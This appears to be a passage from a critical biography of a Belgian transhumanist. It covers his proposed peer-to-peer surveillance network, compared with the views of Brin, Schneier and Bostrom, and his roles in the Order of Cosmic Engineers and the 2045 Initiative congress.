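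Future mass murderers are difficult to screen for because they are extremely rare. Suppose 100 of the world's 8 billion people would become SIMADs, and a test correctly identifies 99% of them and clears 99% of everyone else. Such a test would be far more accurate than any real test of violent intentions.

| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | About 8 billion |
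| Flagged by the test | 99 | About 80 million |
| Cleared by the test | 1 | About 7.92 billion |

Only about one in 800,000 of the people flagged would be a real threat. The authorities would have to investigate nearly as many people as live in Germany, and the suspicion could do lasting damage to many harmless people. The test would also miss one attacker, and the argument for SIMAD is that one attacker is enough to cause massive destruction.

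The number of attackers is an assumption, but a higher number wouldn't make the test workable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people, and only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be dangerous. Further tests could reduce the number of people flagged, but each would also miss some attackers.

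Bostrom imagines that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 100 plotters in the world, even that standard would require a test that wrongly flagged no more than about one person in 800,000, compared with one in a hundred for the test above.

Besides screening, Van Nedervelde wanted the United Nations and similar bodies to be able to react quickly to an existential threat, and he suggested emergency defences against nanoweapons, such as electromagnetic pulses.

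### Who would run the network?

Sousveillance protects people only if they have roughly the same access as the authorities, so Van Nedervelde proposed that citizens build, own and operate the network themselves. His "People's P2P Panopticon" would be an open-source system that volunteers would fund and develop, then give to humanity as a "peace-gift". He wanted several independent networks to run alongside the ones governments would inevitably have. Machines would do most of the monitoring on all of them.

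The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that equal access would not be enough. In *Privacy and Power* (Schneier on Security, 2008), a reply to arguments like David Brin's for mutual openness, he gives the example of a police officer who asks for someone's identification and can then use the name to search databases or put the person on a watch list. Learning the officer's name in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier argues that information is worth more to those who are already powerful, so sharing it equally can widen the gap in power.

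One reader replied that in a truly transparent society the citizen could also inspect the officer's searches and expose any abuse. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the officer can still make an arrest and the citizen can't. Schneier favours cameras that point at the powerful. He describes a murder suspect in New York who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. After the detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place, prosecutors charged him with perjury. Sousveillance worked there because it gave the weaker side evidence it had lacked, whereas van Nedervelde's network would strengthen both sides.

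Even if machines did the watching, someone would have to decide what counts as suspicious and check the alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, it would still raise more than two million false alarms a day. Whoever handled them would have a great deal of power, and volunteers would struggle to keep up with a government's staff and computers.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes while protecting liberty. He points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, few independent participants and no real competition, so there are obvious improvements to try. Van Nedervelde's parallel networks would provide all three. But Nielsen also thinks that surveillance tends towards monopoly. If he is right, the networks might not stay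 independent for long.

### Brin and Bostrom

Van Nedervelde's proposal draws openly on Brin's ideas. *SecurityPreserver* cites Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998), whose first chapter compares two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In Brin's *The Challenge of an Open Society*, only the police can view the footage in the first city. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those in the police control room. Crime has almost vanished from both cities, but only in the second are the police held to account. Brin thought it was too late to stop the cameras and that the remaining choice was who would control them.

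Brin and van Nedervelde disagree about surveillance in the home. In Brin's second city "homes are sacrosanct" and some indoor places ban cameras. Van Nedervelde's dust would have to be indoors, because that is where people plan attacks and where most domestic violence happens. Brin also asks whether convicted criminals should have access to the cameras, since they could use them to follow someone home. The question is harder for van Nedervelde, whose system would let them follow the person inside. His plan is closer than Brin's to the futurist Jamais Cascio's prediction of a world where everyone records everyone else. P2P Foundation's *James Cascio on the Participatory Panopticon* says such a world "spells the end of privacy and the end of secrecy".

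Bostrom's paper reaches a similar conclusion through a more careful argument. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. One way this could happen is if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, which is essentially SIMAD. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

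To show what prevention might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and "freedom officers" review what it finds. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. The names are deliberately Orwellian, and Bostrom warns that even an unused system could become "turnkey totalitarianism". Unlike van Nedervelde, he does not recommend building it, and he says that weighing all the arguments is beyond the scope of his paper.

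Surveillance in Bostrom's example is mostly top-down, although software and human supervisors also monitor the officers. He comes closest to sousveillance in a footnote, where he suggests that the system could send anonymous footage to 100 random citizens and show it to the police only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. Van Nedervelde expected states to stop attacking each other once they could see everything, but Bostrom argues that domestic surveillance won't remove the temptation to attack if a weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and that states need a global authority strong enough to restrain them.

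There is no evidence that van Nedervelde influenced Bostrom, whose reference list includes neither van Nedervelde nor Brin. All three men reportedly belonged to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's task force, so they may have discussed these ideas, but the argument was also common enough for Bostrom to have reached it independently.

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that need no universal surveillance. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Laboratories could also run background checks on staff who handle dangerous organisms. These measures would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, which van Nedervelde singled out as a near-term danger, but not the risks from nanotechnology or nuclear war.

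## Transhumanist groups, conferences and the singularity

Van Nedervelde feared nanotechnology as a weapon but also saw it as his best hope of living indefinitely. He expected it to revive people preserved after death, either by repairing a frozen body (cryonics) or by giving a new body to a personality stored in a computer. This hope is a theme of his work for transhumanist groups, especially the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which he co-founded in 2008, and the 2045 Initiative, whose New York congress he helped to run in 2013.

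### The Order of Cosmic Engineers

The Order aimed to fill the universe with intelligence. Giulio Prisco, an Italian virtual reality consultant and former European Space Agency manager, played a leading part in it. He announced the Order at an online conference on the future of religion on 4 and 5 June 2008, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, a profile of the group that later replaced the Order. The first large meeting took place on 14 June inside the online game *World of Warcraft*, where everyone used characters from the same faction. Van Nedervelde presented the Order at the second, on 20 July, which the biotechnology entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt hosted in Second Life.

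In *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci*, Prisco (2014) names van Nedervelde and Rothblatt among the many co-founders. Others were the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, the author Howard Bloom, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Max More and Natasha Vita-More, a couple who have long been prominent in transhumanism.

The founders called the Order an "unreligion". Van Nedervelde told his audience that religions had once given people company and comfort, but that science had eroded the beliefs behind them. He was glad to see the beliefs go, but he compared the people who gave them up to orphans because they had also lost a loving community. Scientists study some of the same great questions, but they aren't trained to comfort people. An unreligion would keep the friendship, shared activities and ethical insights of a religion and drop its faults: "none of the bad stuff, all of the good stuff".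 According to the Order's prospectus, its members wanted to find things out and to build, rather than believe anything on faith.

The programme he presented has more than a dozen steps, which fall into five stages:

1. Build a worldwide community, and virtual worlds good enough to live in permanently.
2. Improve human minds and bodies, and learn to preserve consciousness so that people can upload their minds, that is, transfer them to computers.
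3. Turn ordinary matter into computers, starting with molecules and working up to the scale of the cosmos, while members link their minds into a "meta-mind society".
4. Answer the ultimate questions about where reality comes from and what it is for.
5. Create new universes, with physical laws adjusted to allow even more computing.

After that the members would contemplate, think and be. Van Nedervelde said there was "no tongue-in-cheek here whatsoever".

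Van Nedervelde thought nanotechnology would serve both the early and the late stages. Computronium is a hypothetical material arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and he described it as very mature nanotechnology, the same kind that would revive a frozen person. E-spaces had already made an animation of a tiny robot replacing a neuron in a human brain.

Nobody knows whether an uploaded mind would be conscious or whether anyone can make a universe, so members of a group that rejected faith needed a good deal of it to accept the programme. They could reply that these were engineering goals and not beliefs, but that only partly answers the objection, because it makes no sense to plan a new universe without thinking that one is possible.

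The founders also disagreed about whether they were starting a religion. Van Nedervelde said an unreligion was too different from a religion to count as one. Prisco would accept the label "religious" if it meant seeking meaning and transcendence, and he later described the *World of Warcraft* meeting as a religious ritual. Bainbridge went further, arguing in an essay for the think tank IEET that every human society has had religion because it serves universal needs. He imagined a new religion that would require "extreme discipline" from its members.

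Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies who followed these groups in virtual worlds, considers transhumanism fundamentally religious. He argues that its followers use technology to seek what people have usually sought from religion, such as freedom from ageing and death. In his article *There and Back Again*, he calls popular accounts of uploading "authentic fakes", secular practices that serve a real religious function for transhumanists. Geraci's view fits the Order better than van Nedervelde's own description does, because the Order's programme offers survival after death, a purpose for the universe and, at the end, an act of creation.

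The Order did not last. Prisco blamed the founders' failure to agree on its core concepts and concluded that "fast design-by-committee doesn't work for new religions". Members were still writing to its mailing list in June 2010, but that October Prisco presented the Turing Church, which had no central doctrine and effectively succeeded the Order. Van Nedervelde was not on the panel at the new group's first workshop that November, nor was he among its editors or administrators in 2019. He had hoped the Order would provide the personal, emotional support that clergy give, which the World Religions and Spirituality Project observes is generally lacking in transhumanism.

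### Longer lives by choice

In the same talk, van Nedervelde argued that people should decide for themselves how long to live. He said nobody should stop those who want a much longer life, provided they don't shorten or otherwise harm the lives of others, and nobody should press it on those who don't want it. Legislators and judges would settle the conflicts. He thought biotechnology might extend lives before nanotechnology matured, and gave the example of the SENS project of Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who believes medicine can deal with all seven causes of ageing he has identified.

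The condition about harm is hard to meet because people who live longer go on using food, water and housing. In *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, their report on the New York congress, Dillow and Krasnove (2013) pointed out that longer average lives would increase misery where resources are scarce. At the same congress, James Martin, who founded the Oxford Martin School, warned that a famine could kill more than a billion people by the middle of the century. The material plenty that the Foresight Institute expected from nanotechnology would solve this problem, but van Nedervelde thought biotechnology might extend lives first, in which case the population would grow before that plenty existed.

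He also reminded opponents that life expectancy in 1900 was about 50 (he didn't say where), so they had already gained years from sewers, hygiene, better food and medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks today's life span is natural. It is weaker evidence that lives can become much longer, since a large part of the gain came from saving infants and children, not from slowing ageing.

For van Nedervelde, the purpose of a very long life was to have time for the great questions of why we exist, what reality is and where everything is going. In the Order's programme, the answers come only after its members have rebuilt much of the universe, so hearing them would require a very long life. Lazar Puhalo, a religious speaker at the 2013 congress, told The Moscow Times (2013) that he expected immortality to be "deathly boring". A lifelong search for answers is a reasonable reply to him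 for people who would enjoy it. Others wouldn't need a reply under van Nedervelde's principle that nobody has to justify wanting to live.

In the same talk he relayed what he called a relatively conservative forecast by leading nanotechnology experts, who would be surprised if the powerful form of the technology entered mainstream use before 2025 or after 2040. The forecast was right about 2025, and 2040 is still fourteen years away. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into tiny shapes and simple machines, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory.

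Van Nedervelde's own forecast for mainstream use seems to have slipped in five years from the early 2030s, the middle of his earlier range, to about 2040. When he forecast a nanotechnology weapon by about 2040 in 2013, he assumed that anyone could buy a molecular factory, which is more or less what mainstream use means.

### The 2045 Initiative

Dmitry Itskov, a wealthy Russian internet entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) lists its two main scientific aims as moving a person's mind into an artificial body and extending life to the point of immortality. The deadline was 2045, the year in which Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity.

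Itskov planned to reach this goal in stages. The Kurzweil Library's *Global Future 2045* (2013), the preliminary programme for the congress, describes three of them. With Avatar A, a person would control a humanlike robot remotely, for example through a direct link to the brain. With Avatar B, a life-support machine would keep a human brain alive and connect it to such a robot. Avatar C would replace the brain with an artificial one and transfer the self into it. In a fourth stage, these minds would receive bodies far more capable than human ones.

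Van Nedervelde explained the plan to a small group of space enthusiasts on Tenerife in January 2013. The newsletter of the AIAA Houston Section (2013), a branch of the American aerospace engineers' society, reported that he fully supported the Initiative and hoped to become immortal in his lifetime. He will turn 78 in 2045, the Initiative's deadline.

The step from Avatar B to Avatar C is the most doubtful. A brain in a robot is still the same brain, so there is good reason to think the person has survived. An artificial brain might hold a copy who remembers being the original, while the original is dead. A common answer is to replace neurons one at a time, as in the E-spaces animation, so that there is no single moment when the person is swapped for a copy. But a gradual change can still end in a different person. People who die before the technology is ready also face a practical problem,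 because freezing may destroy the fine brain structures that hold the mind, leaving nothing to transfer.

The congress took place at Lincoln Center in New York on 15 and 16 June 2013. Besides Kurzweil and Martin, the speakers included the geneticist George Church, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Roger Penrose and several religious leaders. Three of the Order's founders, Goertzel, Rothblatt and Vita-More, are also on the speakers' list.

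The audience saw mostly early work towards Avatar A. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist, showed an android made to look like him, and Nigel Ackland, who had lost an arm in an industrial accident, demonstrated a prosthetic hand that responded to signals from his muscles. The organisers had also advertised a talking robot head of Itskov made by the robot designer David Hanson, but it never appeared. Dambrot attributed Hanson and Goertzel's absence from the stage to a scheduling conflict, but Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013) reported that Hanson was late and Itskov disliked the unfinished robot.

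Van Nedervelde's encyclopedia entry describes him as a keynote speaker at the congress, but the *Forbes* report it cites describes him as the emcee. *Forbes* is almost certainly right. Global Future 2045's *Acknowledgements*, part of the published proceedings, lists 35 speakers by name and includes him among the congress staff. The list is not exhaustive, but the organisers are very unlikely to have left out a keynote speaker. Robohub names Martin and Kurzweil as the keynote speakers, and Dambrot adds a keynote by Itskov.

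Kurzweil told the congress that in probably less than 15 years, science would be adding more than a year to life expectancy each year. That period ends in 2028, and life expectancy in rich countries is still rising far more slowly. Itskov thought an immortality industry could be well under way by 2033, but nobody has yet kept a human brain alive in a robot or transferred a mind out of a brain. Both men expected falling prices to make the technology affordable for ordinary people, as had happened with mobile phones. Martin was less sure and predicted that those with the best enhancements would become a new aristocracy.

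Puhalo objected that machines might not be able to hold everything that makes people human. Itskov agreed that part of the human experience would be lost even if his plan worked, but said it was worth it.

### Space settlements and bunkers

The Scientific Preparatory Academy for Cosmic Explorers (SPACE) organised the Tenerife meeting, a retreat for about a dozen people. Ge (2012), one of the group's founders, wrote in *SPACE* that it wanted to create a four-year university of space studies and eventually open campuses in orbit, on asteroids and on the Moon.

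Van Nedervelde also joined the group for a lunch discussion about preserving humanity, and much of the discussion was about his surveillance proposal. He suggested that people might survive a catastrophe in space habitats, settlements on other worlds or underground bunkers like those the Swiss built during the Second World War.

Bunkers are the more practical of these for now, as other talks at the retreat made clear. A student presented a design for a spacecraft that could carry twelve people for two or three years. The AIAA Houston Section expected it to cost far more than the F-35 fighter, which it put at about $1 trillion. Another speaker noted that in more than fifty years of human spaceflight, nobody had tested how much gravity people need to stay healthy. People in a settlement on the Moon or Mars would have to live in low gravity for generations. But bunkers would be less useful against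 the self-copying machines that van Nedervelde feared, because the machines would be on Earth too.

### Advisory roles and later activity

His other posts and appearances in the movement are mostly minor, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Role | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Counsel Member", Singularity Institute | By July 2008 | Biography printed with his 2008 talk |
| Materials jury member, World Technology Network | By July 2008 | Same biography |
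| Sousveillance and security expert, P2P Foundation | By July 2008 | Same biography |
| Guest, radio roundtable on transhumanism | July 2007 | Coast to Coast AM lists the programme, which had five guests; the date comes from his encyclopedia entry |
| Speaker, SPACE retreat | January 2013 | AIAA Houston Section |
| Adviser, Adaptive A.I. Inc. | Unknown | No independent confirmation |
| Adviser, Extropy Institute | Unknown | No independent confirmation |
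| Speaker, Transvision conferences | Unknown | No independent confirmation |
| Technoprogressive Declaration | 2014 | No independent confirmation |

Van Nedervelde's title of "Counsel Member" at the Singularity Institute sounds like his most important, because the institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The biography doesn't explain what a Counsel Member did. It may have been an informal advisory role, and the title alone doesn't show that he did research at the institute or had a say in how it was run.

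It is plausible, given the people he knew, that van Nedervelde advised Adaptive A.I. Inc., a company that tried to build general-purpose AI, and the Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, so he would have advised it before then. Transvision was the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association. The Technoprogressive Declaration called for safe new technologies that everyone could use.

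An older version of his encyclopedia entry also said that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) cites him. The claim is unconfirmed and may refer only to the acknowledgements. Thanks from Kurzweil would show that the two were in contact, but not that the book relied on van Nedervelde's ideas.

There is little record of him in the movement after 2014. His part in a Belgian debate in 2015 and in a 2018 article about a "World Ethical Day" is unconfirmed. The clearest sign of more recent activity is a commercial project, E-spaces' model of the Moon's south polar region, where several space agencies hope to build a base.
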